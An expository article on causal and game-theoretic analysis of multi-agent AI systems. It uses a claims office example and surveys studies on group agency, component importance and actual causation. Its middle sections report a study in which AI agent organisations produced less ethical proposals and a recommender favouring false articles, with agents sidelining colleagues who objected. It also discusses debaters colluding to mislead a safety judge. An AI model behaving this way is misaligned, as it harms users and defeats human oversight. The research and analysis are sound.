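Agents that share a goal cannot always be treated as one. Suppose that two agents each choose between an old and a new file format. Both get 2 if they both choose the new one, 1 if they both choose the old one, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. But if both agents are using the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there if each best-responds to the other. The detailed model therefore has two equilibria while the single-agent model has one, so the two agents cannot be merged in this case.

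The paper shows that a different standard of rationality reverses the result. If each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both pick the new format and the pair behaves as one agent. Whether a group counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how its members reason about each other. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* discusses a related problem. It describes a fully automated AI firm that one observer could treat as a market and another as a utility maximiser, and argues that the firm could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

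Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if none of the members' policies responds to changes in any other mechanism, the merged node cannot be a non-trivial agent. The result requires that every setting of the coarse model correspond to some intervention in the detailed one, and that the simplification not merge different inputs to the group. If it merged them, the group could seem to adapt when only the mix of inputs behind a single coarse value had changed. The two readers in the claims office have fixed error rates, so we can merge them into a node but not into an agent.

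### Scores for voting rules

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffers from the world total. The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form:

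U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences.

The experimenters then make pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They train a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into changes in the countries' preferences, and test it on 500 more. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its level from before any change. The table shows absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

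| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments between citizens give them a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as the country's assumed utility, so the coarse model is exact in theory. The remaining error comes from estimation, and the result mainly confirms that the method works. The median vote result is more informative, because a country using that rule was not guaranteed to behave like a single agent.

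The result for the random dictator is harder to interpret. This rule picks one citizen from each country at random and follows that citizen's preferences. Its baseline error is almost four times that of the other rules, which suggests that much of the error comes from the random draw. A single predicted number can't capture that randomness, whereas the formal definition compares whole probability distributions. The negative score shows that this model predicts badly, but a model that included the draw might do better. A poor score can also mean that the modeller assumed the wrong form of utility.

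### Shared intentions and agents made of agents

Many philosophers require more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise the debate, Michael Bratman's *Shared Agency* (2014) belongs to a tradition that grounds group agency in shared intentions and joint commitments. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), require the group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both, but its members needn't share beliefs or desires.

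These views can disagree about the same group. The actor and the critic pass the behavioural test without any shared intention. Two people who sincerely want the new file format, but are each waiting for the other to switch, might share an intention and still fail the test. The behavioural test is practical for AI organisations because it doesn't require deciding first whether a language model can have intentions. But the evidence that a group passes is only as good as the range of changes someone has tried. Two organisations might respond identically to all of those changes, one because a planner directs every member and the other because the members negotiate. The first would behave very differently from the second if its planner failed, so internal structure still matters to an investigator.

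Jan Kulveit leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). Kulveit wants a theory of agents composed of other agents, which he calls hierarchical agency. His *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for such systems. One of his requirements is that the objects at every level be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent.

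The account by Jørgensen and colleagues meets this requirement, since citizens and countries are both decision-makers with utilities. It describes relations between levels less well. Kulveit also wants to express goals that one level has about another, such as a company's aim of making its employees more loyal. In the voting study, the country appears as an agent only in the coarse model and its citizens appear only in the detailed one, so neither model can contain an arrow from the country's goal to its citizens.

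### What the account has not been tested on

Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually. They have not yet tested their account on such systems. Their evidence is small mathematical examples and the simulated votes, and they only sketch how the method might apply to language models. One possible use is in debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters colluded, they could become a collective agent with some other aim, and the judge could no longer rely on either to expose the other's mistakes.

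The result that rules out collective agency might offer some assurance here, but whether it applies to language models depends on a modelling choice. If we treat a model with frozen weights as having a fixed policy, and a prompt about new circumstances as just another input, the result rules out collective agency almost automatically, even for debaters that coordinate well. If we treat the prompt as helping to set the policy, the result no longer applies to debaters that adapt to their prompts.

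Another gap is that the models describe equilibria, while agents that learn at the same time may cycle through strategies and never reach one. Agents that are only approximately rational are less of a problem, because the modeller can choose a looser standard of rationality.

A test on a real claims office could follow the design of the voting study. The experimenter would change what the office gains or loses from its decisions, for example by penalising late payments more than wrong ones, and tell all the agents about the change. After many such changes, she would check whether a model of one agent with one goal predicted the payments better than a baseline. Shen and colleagues' finding that some AI organisations behave worse than the single model inside them doesn't show whether those organisations can be treated as one agent, because a group can behave badly without pursuing any goal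 of its own.

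## How much a component matters on average

When an outcome either happens or doesn't, as with a wrong payment, a component's average effect is the difference between two probabilities. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, write it as

P(y) after do(X = x) − P(y) after do(X = x*)

where y is the outcome and x* is the value to compare x with. For reader A in the claims office, x is a wrong sum, x* is a right one and y is a wrong payment. If reader A gets every sum wrong, every proposal is wrong too, and the office pays the wrong amount whenever the checker misses the error, which has probability 0.20. If reader A is always right, the probability is the 0.02 already found for do(A = 0). Reader A's average effect is therefore 0.18. For the checker it is 0.19, because a checker that missed every error would let through all the wrong proposals (0.19) and one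 that missed none would let through no wrong proposals.

### Average effect and gain from repair

A manager who can repair only reader A or the checker starts from the office as it is, with a wrong-payment rate of 0.038, and the gain from a repair is the fall from that rate. The numbers above would mislead her because they make the two look about equally important.

| Node | Rate if it is always 1 | Rate if it is always 0 | Average effect | Gain from repair |
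|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| Reader B | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| Writer's proposal | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| Checker | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.038 |
| Approver | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.038 |

Repairing the checker prevents more than twice as many wrong payments as repairing reader A, although their average effects are similar. The average effect compares a component that always fails with one that never does, so it ignores how often the component actually fails. Reader A fails on one claim in ten, while the checker would miss one error in five. When a component's errors are independent of everything else that affects the outcome, the gain from repair is its error rate times its average effect. That gives 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for reader A and 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038 for the checker.

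All these numbers depend on the rest of the office. Reader A's effect is 0.9 × 0.2, the chance that reader B is right times the chance that the checker misses an error. If the office installed a checker that missed only one error in twenty, reader A's effect would fall to 0.045 even though reader A had not changed. The gains from separate repairs also can't simply be added together. Repairing one reader prevents 18 wrong payments per thousand claims, but repairing both prevents 38 rather than 36, because the claims that both readers get wrong need both repairs.

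### When both readers make the same mistakes

Now suppose both readers run on the same model and copy its errors exactly, so A = B = M, where M is 1 with probability 0.1. The proposal is then wrong with probability 0.1, and the rate of wrong payments is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

In the office's records, every wrong payment now comes with an error by reader A, and 20% of the claims that reader A got wrong end in a wrong payment. Despite this correlation, repairing reader A alone would leave the rate of wrong payments at 0.02, because reader B still gets the same claims wrong and one wrong sum is enough to spoil the proposal. Repairing M, for example by training the shared model on the handwriting it misreads, corrects both readers and removes every wrong payment.

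Reader A's average effect is still 0.18, since forcing it to be wrong gives a rate of 0.20 and forcing it to be right gives 0.02. A component can therefore have a large average effect even when repairing it would gain nothing. Multiplying reader A's error rate by its average effect would predict a gain of 0.018, but that prediction is wrong here because reader A's errors are no longer independent of reader B's.

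Giving reader A a different model could make things worse. If the new model erred just as often but independently of the old one, more claims would contain at least one wrong sum, and the rate would return to the original example's 0.038. A different model helps if both readers add up the same receipts and the writer goes wrong only when both do. In that case, moving from shared to independent errors lowers the rate from 0.02 to 0.002. Using different models therefore helps when agents check the same work, but it can hurt when each does a separate part and every part has to be right.

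### Removing, silencing and replacing an agent

Engineers often measure how much a component matters by running the system without it, which they call ablation. There are several ways to do this with an agent. Silencing an agent blocks its messages but leaves everyone else expecting them. Removing it usually also means telling the other agents that it is gone and giving its work to someone else. Replacing it puts another model or person in the same role.

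Suppose we ablate the checker so that it gives no verdict. The equation H = K doesn't cover what the approver does in that case, so the model needs a new value for K and a new rule for H. If the approver signs everything, the rate of wrong payments rises to 0.19. If they read each proposal and catch half the errors, it is 0.095. If they refuse to sign without a verdict, it is zero, but no customer gets paid. The result of the ablation therefore depends on how the approver responds.

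Ablation measures what a component contributes now, which can differ from the gain from repairing it. If the approver signs everything, the checker prevents 152 wrong payments per thousand claims, so silencing it adds that many. A perfect checker would prevent another 38. A checker that caught nothing would score zero in an ablation, yet it would be the most useful component to improve.

Replacing the models in a team can show which roles need a strong one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed stronger and weaker models in web-search teams in which one agent coordinated several workers. In all three model families tested, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with the reverse. For this task, at least, a firm with a limited budget would do better to spend it on the workers.

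Slany, Amling and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, hide one agent's output from the model that writes the final text. Their system, designed for financial audits, stores each agent's findings in a graph of linked facts, and a language model turns the relevant facts into an answer. The test has three steps:

1. Generate an answer from all the agents' findings.
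2. Generate it again with one agent's findings blanked out.
3. Convert both answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and compute 1 − similarity. This is the agent's importance.

In one illustration, a user asks for a summary of one researcher's publications on financial audits. Hiding the publication gives a score of 0.40, the subject area 0.23 and the researcher's name 0.05. In the same test on 100 companies, hiding an agent that should matter for the answer raised its score, but the scores did not add up across agents. When the prompt told the model to focus on the industry sector, the scores only partly reflected that focus.

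The test measures changes in wording. If hiding reader B's deductions changed the proposed payment from $400 to $4,000, the two texts could still be nearly identical, and the change would score lower than a rephrased proposal for the same amount. To find out which agent affects payments, the office would have to compare the payments.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An average effect includes everything that happens because other agents and people react. Triantafyllou and colleagues study such reactions in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI agent suggests a treatment, and a clinician accepts it or overrides it with another. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died, but the patient would have survived if the AI had suggested treatment E. E wouldn't necessarily be the better treatment, because the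 clinician might have overridden it with treatment F, and F might have saved the patient.

To tell these cases apart, they define the agent-specific effect using three versions of the run, which they call worlds:

- World 1: the AI suggests E and the clinician reacts to it.
- World 2: the AI suggests C, as it really did.
- World 3: the AI suggests C, but the clinician does what they would have done in world 1.

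The effect that passes through the clinician is the difference in outcome between world 3 and world 2.

| | The clinician would override E with F, which works | The clinician would accept E, which works |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Survives | Survives |
| World 2 | Dies | Dies |
| World 3 | Survives, because the clinician overrides C with F | Dies, because the clinician accepts C |
| Effect through the clinician | 1 | 0 |

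With several rounds of treatment, any other agents act in world 3 as they did in world 2. The more familiar path-specific effects, which switch off selected arrows in the graph, don't work well here. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI and take over only when the patient becomes critical. If the arrow from the first treatment to the patient's condition is switched off, the condition never changes, so the measure misses the clinician's reaction. Leaving that arrow on can produce a positive measure even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

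Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure in a simulation of up to 20 rounds in which a computer program played the clinician. From runs in which treatment failed, they selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the simulated clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this set had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. An evaluator who looked only at total effects would have credited the AI's suggestions with benefits that depended on the clinician stepping in.

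The same could happen in a real claims office. A new prompt for the writer might reduce wrong payments only because the approver reads the new format more carefully. That gain could disappear when the office changes its approver, but a gain from better arithmetic would remain.

Estimating these effects is difficult because world 3 depends on how the clinician would have reacted in a run that never took place. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, in general, neither records nor experiments are enough once the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Their solution assumes that each variable's possible values have an order, and that a larger random input never produces a lower value. In a test on a simple game, using the wrong order could make the estimates much worse. Messages from a language model have no obvious order, so the assumption is hard to justify for AI organisations.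 An engineer who can record and reuse every agent's random draws could avoid this assumption by running the three worlds in turn.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's total effect between the other agents' reactions and changes in the state of the world. It draws on a measure called intrinsic causal contribution for the part due to state changes.

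### What a component adds of its own

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, explain intrinsic causal contribution with three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. The usual intervention measures how late train C would be if train B had arrived on time. Train B's intrinsic contribution counts only the delay that train B adds to the delay caused by train A.

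To calculate it, they write the outcome entirely in terms of the random inputs. In the original claims office, with independent readers, this gives

Y = (A or B) and K

The writer and the approver do not appear, because neither has a random input of its own. A component's contribution is the amount by which learning its random input reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

(uncertainty about Y given T) − (uncertainty about Y given T and the component's input)

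T is the set of random inputs already known. Uncertainty can be measured as the variance, which for wrong payments is 0.038 × 0.962, or about 0.037. Learning the checker's input first reduces the variance by 0.006, but learning it last reduces it by 0.030. Janzing and colleagues therefore average over all possible orders using the Shapley value, a general method for dividing a total. The checker then contributes 48.9% of the variance, each reader contributes 25.6%, and the writer and the approver contribute nothing.

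The approver's intrinsic contribution is zero because at present they only relay the checker's verdict. Their average effect is still 0.19, and instructing them to reject every wrong proposal would stop every wrong payment. Janzing and colleagues describe a similar case, in which three authors in turn each add a section to a document. Each author's contribution is their own section, but the third might blame the second for leaving the first's errors uncorrected. The approver's power to stop a payment also matters, which intrinsic contribution doesn't measure.

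The result also depends on which components the map includes. If the map left out the checker, the analysis would attribute the checker's randomness, and the 48.9%, to the approver. A map with too few nodes can therefore make a person who only passes on a verdict look like the main source of error.

The measure is also limited because it only covers variation. If the checker missed every error, its behaviour would never vary and its contribution would be zero, although repairing it would prevent 190 wrong payments in a thousand claims. Janzing and colleagues accept this for trains because they treat a large average delay as a flaw in the timetable and large variation as a problem in running the trains. An office that wants fewer wrong payments cares about the average as well as the variation, so it should also look at the gain from repair.

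### Replacing one agent with an organisation

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure the effect of a much larger change, replacing a single agent with an organisation of agents that run on the same model. They give both the same 12 tasks. Ten ask an AI consultancy for a business proposal, and each of these is based on conduct that a US federal agency took enforcement action against, such as a bank's discrimination against minority borrowers. In the other two, a software team is asked to build either a news recommender, where false articles attract more views, or a policy for treating intensive-care patients for sepsis, where treatment is expensive.

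Each result gets a business score and an ethics score, both between 0 and 1. Language models grade the consultancy's proposals, and the ethics score measures how well a proposal follows the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. The software's scores come from running the code and measuring, for example, the share of false articles it recommends.

With Claude Opus 4.1, consultancy organisations scored 0.550 higher than single agents on business and 0.483 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and refusals get high ethics scores, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also scored the organisations lower for ethics, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

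The effect of −0.483 is the combined effect of several differences between an organisation and a single agent. An organisation has several prompts and an email system, and it divides the work among agents with narrower roles. Shen and colleagues told the single agent to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison can't show which of the remaining differences produced it.

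#### Separating the model from the organisation

To find out whether a newer model would close the gap, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and fitted the equation

score = β₁ × organisation + β₂ × new model + β₃ × (organisation and new model)

together with an adjustment for each consultancy task. β₁ is the gap between organisations and single agents with the old model, β₂ is the effect of the new model on a single agent, and β₃ is the change in the gap. The gap with the new model is therefore β₁ + β₃.

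| Ethics score | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change in the gap (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | 0.000 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis policy | −0.154 | +0.147 | −0.007 |

The gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. On the news recommender, the new model raised ethics scores by 0.213 for both single agents and organisations, so the gap didn't change. An organisation's effect on ethics therefore depends on both the model and the task, and testing the model on its own can't reliably predict it.

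In the consultancy, adding β₂ and β₃ shows that organisations scored 0.504 higher on ethics with the new model but 0.575 lower on business. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both had low ethics scores, so there was no similar gap between them to close.

#### Ninety organisations

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy. They varied who reported to whom, the number of agents (from 3 to 16), the mix of roles and who could email whom. They also varied the share of agents with benign prompts rather than prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics.

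A larger share of benign agents raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. The shape of the organisation mattered less, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke designs, in which communication runs through a central agent, did slightly worse on both scores. The best trade-offs between the two scores came from organisations made up entirely of benign agents or entirely of agents told to ignore ethics, and mixed organisations always did worse than some alternative.

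These differences between organisations are small. They are consistent with the much larger gap between an organisation and a single agent, which is also a difference in structure.

#### Evidence from experiments and from transcripts

Experiments measured the effects of the model, the organisation and the prompts by varying them, but the explanations for the gap come mainly from reading transcripts. In those transcripts, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections worked without considering ethics. Agents who raised objections were ignored and then left off later emails. Agents also tended to add caveats to a colleague's harmful proposal instead of rejecting it.

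In one run of the news recommender, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they looked false. False articles made up 88% of the organisation's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Neither agent had seen the other's work, which makes the division of labour a plausible cause. But one run can't show how often this happens or whether better communication would have prevented it.

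Counts across all the runs provide somewhat stronger evidence. Of 50 single agents, 30 built recommenders that combined a language model with fixed safeguards, while 37 of 50 organisations relied on a language model without such safeguards. This shows that working as an organisation changed the design of the software, but it doesn't explain why. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving every agent the full brief, or by preventing agents from dropping a colleague from their emails, and measuring whether the ethics gap shrank.

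### How much the structure matters

Kim and colleagues found much larger effects of structure, but they measured how often agents completed their tasks, not ethics. They compared a single agent with four kinds of organisation: agents that work independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents that discuss the task as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

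| Task | Best organisation | Worst organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis benefits from multiple agents because they can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Crafting an item, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting step was necessary. Because the total computing budget was fixed, the extra messages also left less of it for the task.

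Organising agents changed performance by only −0.3% on average across all tasks and structures, even though it helps a great deal on some tasks and does serious harm on others. The weak effect of structure in Shen and colleagues' 90 consultancies might hide similar differences between tasks.

#### The 17-fold error figure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are easy to misread as a comparison of how often the systems fail. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of actual failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3.

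The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and independent teams on 37.0%, so they failed on 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. For the ratio to be 17.2, independent teams would have to fail on more than 100% of tasks.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points to the same conclusion. If n agents work on separate parts of a task, err independently and each fail with the same probability, the whole task can fail at most n times as often as one agent. In the claims office, two readers with an error rate of 0.1 produce a wrong proposal with probability 0.19, which is 1.9 times the rate for one reader. The same passage cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4, but under these assumptions a team would need at least 18 agents to reach 17.2.

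Kim and colleagues' own regression gives little reason to blame amplified errors for poor results. Error amplification has no significant effect after controlling for other features of coordination (p = 0.658). The regression is not a strong test, however, because each structure has a single amplification value across all tasks, which makes the effect of amplification hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between the structures.

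#### Dividing information on purpose

In *Artificial organisations* (2026), Waites argues that the right structure can make unreliable agents reliable. His system has a composer that drafts a document, a corroborator that checks the draft against the sources, and a critic that judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 writing tasks, the corroborator found fabricated claims in 52% of drafts. Quality improved by 79% over an average of 4.3 rounds. When a task was impossible without inventing facts, the system moved towards refusing honestly without being told to.

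These results do not measure the effect of the structure, because the study did not compare it with a different structure. A single agent might have improved its draft as much by revising it four times. Waites presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments.

Waites proposes dividing information so that the critic judges the argument without seeing the sources, while the corroborator gets everything it needs to check the facts. In the transcripts from Shen and colleagues, however, dividing information among agents appeared to cause harm. Agents with narrow jobs in the consultancy and the software team often lost sight of the ethical constraint, and no other agent reliably enforced it. Whether dividing information helps may therefore depend on whether some agent has both the information and the authority to stop a bad result.

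*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims that better models won't solve such problems. It reports that large models reach near-total consensus and correct few errors, while small models stay more independent. The results for Opus 4.5 count against the claim as a general rule, since this newer model nearly closed the ethics gap in two of the three settings. The claim fits the news recommender better, because the gap between a single agent and an organisation did not shrink there.

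## What caused one particular result

Average effects summarise many runs, so they can't show what caused one particular wrong payment. Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the bad run, both readers erred, the checker missed the error and the approver signed. An investigator applies the test by changing one of these events and keeping the random inputs the same.

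Neither reader passes the test, because the other's mistake was enough to spoil the proposal. If the checker had caught the error, the approver would have refused to sign and the office would not have made the wrong payment. The approver could also have stopped the payment alone by refusing to sign. The checker and the approver therefore both pass, as does the writer's wrong proposal.

The test does not identify any of the readers as a cause, even though the error started with them. This is overdetermination, in which two or more events occur and each is enough by itself to produce the outcome.

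### Halpern's 2015 definition

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that goes beyond the but-for test, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Under the 2015 definition, an event or set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given run if it meets three conditions:

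1. X = x and the outcome both occurred in that run.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had taken some other value while some set of other variables, F, stayed frozen at the values they had in the run.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets conditions 1 and 2.

If F is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. In a replay, freezing a component means passing on its recorded output even if it would now produce something else. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant events. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

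In the bad run, correcting only one reader leaves the payment wrong, whichever other variables we freeze, but correcting both prevents the wrong payment. The two errors together are therefore a cause, and each is part of that cause. The writer's proposal, the checker's lapse and the approver's signature each pass the but-for test. Any event that passes this test also meets Halpern's conditions, so each of the three is a cause on its own.

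The 2001 and 2005 definitions let the investigator, within limits, give other variables values they did not have in the run. If she supposes that reader B was right, reader A's error decides the outcome. Each reader's error is therefore a full cause under these definitions. Each would also be a full cause if the writer went wrong only when both readers did, even though correcting either reader alone would then have prevented the wrong payment. The 2015 definition distinguishes the two cases, since each error is a full cause only in the second. This distinction matters to a manager who wants to know how many repairs would have prevented the wrong payment.

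If both readers erred because of a weakness in their shared model, the node M for that weakness passes the but-for test even though neither reader does. An investigator who leaves M off the map will miss that fixing this weakness alone would have prevented the result.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each event a score instead of a yes or no. If an event is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise it is

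1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. For reader A, one change is enough, because its error becomes decisive once reader B is right. Its score is therefore 1/2. The checker's lapse is already decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1.

| Event in the bad run | But-for test | 2015 definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
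| Reader A's wrong sum | Fails | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Reader B's wrong sum | Fails | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Writer's wrong proposal | Passes | Cause | 1 |
| Checker's lapse | Passes | Cause | 1 |
| Approver's signature | Passes | Cause | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern based the score on the 2001 definition, so a reader can score above 0 without being a full cause under the 2015 definition.

The scores in the table add up to 4. They need not add up to 1, because each measures how close one event was to being decisive, and several events can be decisive at once. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election among 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a score of 1 and the total is 6. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a score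 of 1/6 and the total is 11/6.

The score is also not the share of the damages that each person owes. Suppose two people throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower has a score of 1/2. But under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine in American tort law, the owner can recover the full $100 from one of them if the other can't pay.

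Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the score to measure fault tolerance. A component with a score of 1 for a good outcome is a single point of failure. In a run where both readers are right and the checker would have caught any error, reader A's correct sum has a score of 1/2 for the correct payment, because a mistake by reader A would have mattered only if the checker had failed too. Every other component also scores 1/2, so no single failure could have produced a wrong payment.

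The score counts changes without considering how likely they were, so Reader B being right counts as one change, just as a rare coincidence would. The score also doesn't reflect what anyone knew, which Chockler and Halpern account for in a separate measure of blame.

### When one error arrives first

An investigator could reach the same verdicts about the bad run without freezing anything, by applying the but-for test to sets of events. Freezing is necessary in cases of preemption, where one event causes the outcome before a second event that would have caused it takes effect.

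Suppose both readers now add up the same receipts and the writer uses whichever sum arrives first. Reader A's wrong sum arrives first, and the writer ignores reader B's equally wrong sum, which arrives a second later. If reader A had sent nothing, the writer would have used reader B's sum. Reader A's message therefore fails the but-for test, even though its sum was the only one that went into the proposal.

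To represent this, the map needs a node for whether the writer uses each sum. Let A and B be 1 if the reader sends a wrong sum and 0 if it sends nothing:

U₁ = A (the writer uses reader A's sum)

U₂ = B and not U₁ (the writer uses reader B's sum)

W = U₁ or U₂

In this run, U₂ is 0. If we freeze it at 0 and remove reader A's message, the writer has no wrong sum to use, so reader A's message is a cause. Removing reader B's message changes nothing, whatever we freeze, because the writer has already used reader A's sum. Reader B's message is therefore not a cause or even part of one. Halpern gives the same analysis of a case where two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive shatters it.

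Without the nodes U₁ and U₂, this case would look just like the bad run, and each message would be part of a cause. The investigator can tell the cases apart only if she can find out which sum the writer used. The result also depends on which values A can take in the map. If reader A could send a right sum, its wrong one would pass the but-for test, because the writer would have used the right sum instead.

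The degree of responsibility is less clear, because it depends on whether we allow an odd combination in which reader A is silent and reader B's sum arrives, but the writer still ignores it. If we allow this, reader A scores 1, because U₂ keeps its actual value and nothing else has to change to make reader A's message decisive. If we don't, we have to imagine that reader B is silent too, and the score falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two values for the child whose rock hits first.

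In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object to holding such an event fixed at all, because a rock's failure to hit is not the action of any agent. They hold both children equally responsible and compare the case to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Physics determines which bullet arrives first, but a court would hold both assassins responsible.

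This is a good objection to using the definition to assign answerability, but it doesn't show that the late bullet caused the death. Similarly, in the claims office, only reader A's sum caused the wrong payment, but a network delay could easily have put reader B's first, so the office has as much reason to repair reader B as reader A.

### A halt never sent and a verdict passed on

An omission can also be a cause. Suppose the office has a monitor that can halt any payment, and it sent no halt in the bad run. If we add a node S for the halt, the last equation becomes Y = W and H and not S. Setting S to 1 would have stopped the payment, so the missing halt passes the but-for test. The trace has no entry for a missing halt, so an investigator who considers only recorded events will overlook it.

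If two monitors could each have halted the payment and neither did, each omission has a score of 1. Adding more monitors doesn't lower these scores, because each monitor could have prevented the outcome alone. If a halt required both monitors to agree, each omission would have a score of 1/2.

Too many omissions could be counted as causes. The office's security agent might also have had the technical ability to halt the payment, although nobody expected it to check sums. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore rank possible situations by how normal they are. A hypothetical situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. If the monitor's job is to halt doubtful payments, it would be normal for it to do so, and its failure to act counts as a cause. It would be less normal for the security agent to halt a payment over a wrong sum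 than to do nothing, so its omission does not count.

Another problem is that the human approver only passes on the checker's verdict, yet both have a score of 1. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a similar case. A car has a detector that signals an obstacle and an assistant that brakes when it receives the signal. If the driver is distracted and the car stops in time, the detector's signal and the assistant's braking are both but-for causes of avoiding the collision, even though the detector's equation only copies whether there is an obstacle.

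The verdict on the approver is defensible, because a refusal would have stopped the payment, but it does not show where the failure began. Measures of what each component itself adds are better for finding that, and by those measures the approver contributes nothing.

### The legal test of a sufficient set

Another way to handle overdetermination is the NESS test from legal theory, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that existed at the time and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. Halpern traces the test to articles Richard Wright published between 1985 and 2001.

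In the bad run, reader A's error and the checker's lapse were together enough for a wrong payment, whatever reader B did. The checker's lapse alone was not enough, so reader A's error passes the test, and reader B's passes for the same reason. Each error is therefore a cause under the test, as it is under the older Halpern-Pearl definitions. Under the 2015 definition, each is only part of a cause. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives conditions under which a version of the test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

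A simple reading of the test can give the wrong answer when one cause preempts another. When the writer uses the first sum to arrive, reader B's late sum and the checker's lapse are also enough for a wrong payment, because the writer would have used reader B's sum if reader A had sent nothing. Reader B's late sum would therefore pass the test, even though the writer never used it. To exclude it, the test must also require that the sufficient set actually brought about the outcome. To check this, an investigator needs the same information about which sum the writer used.

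### How the map affects the verdict

The main objection to definitions of this kind is that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose that we add a node N to the original claims office, which is 1 if only reader B is wrong:

N = B and not A

W = A or N

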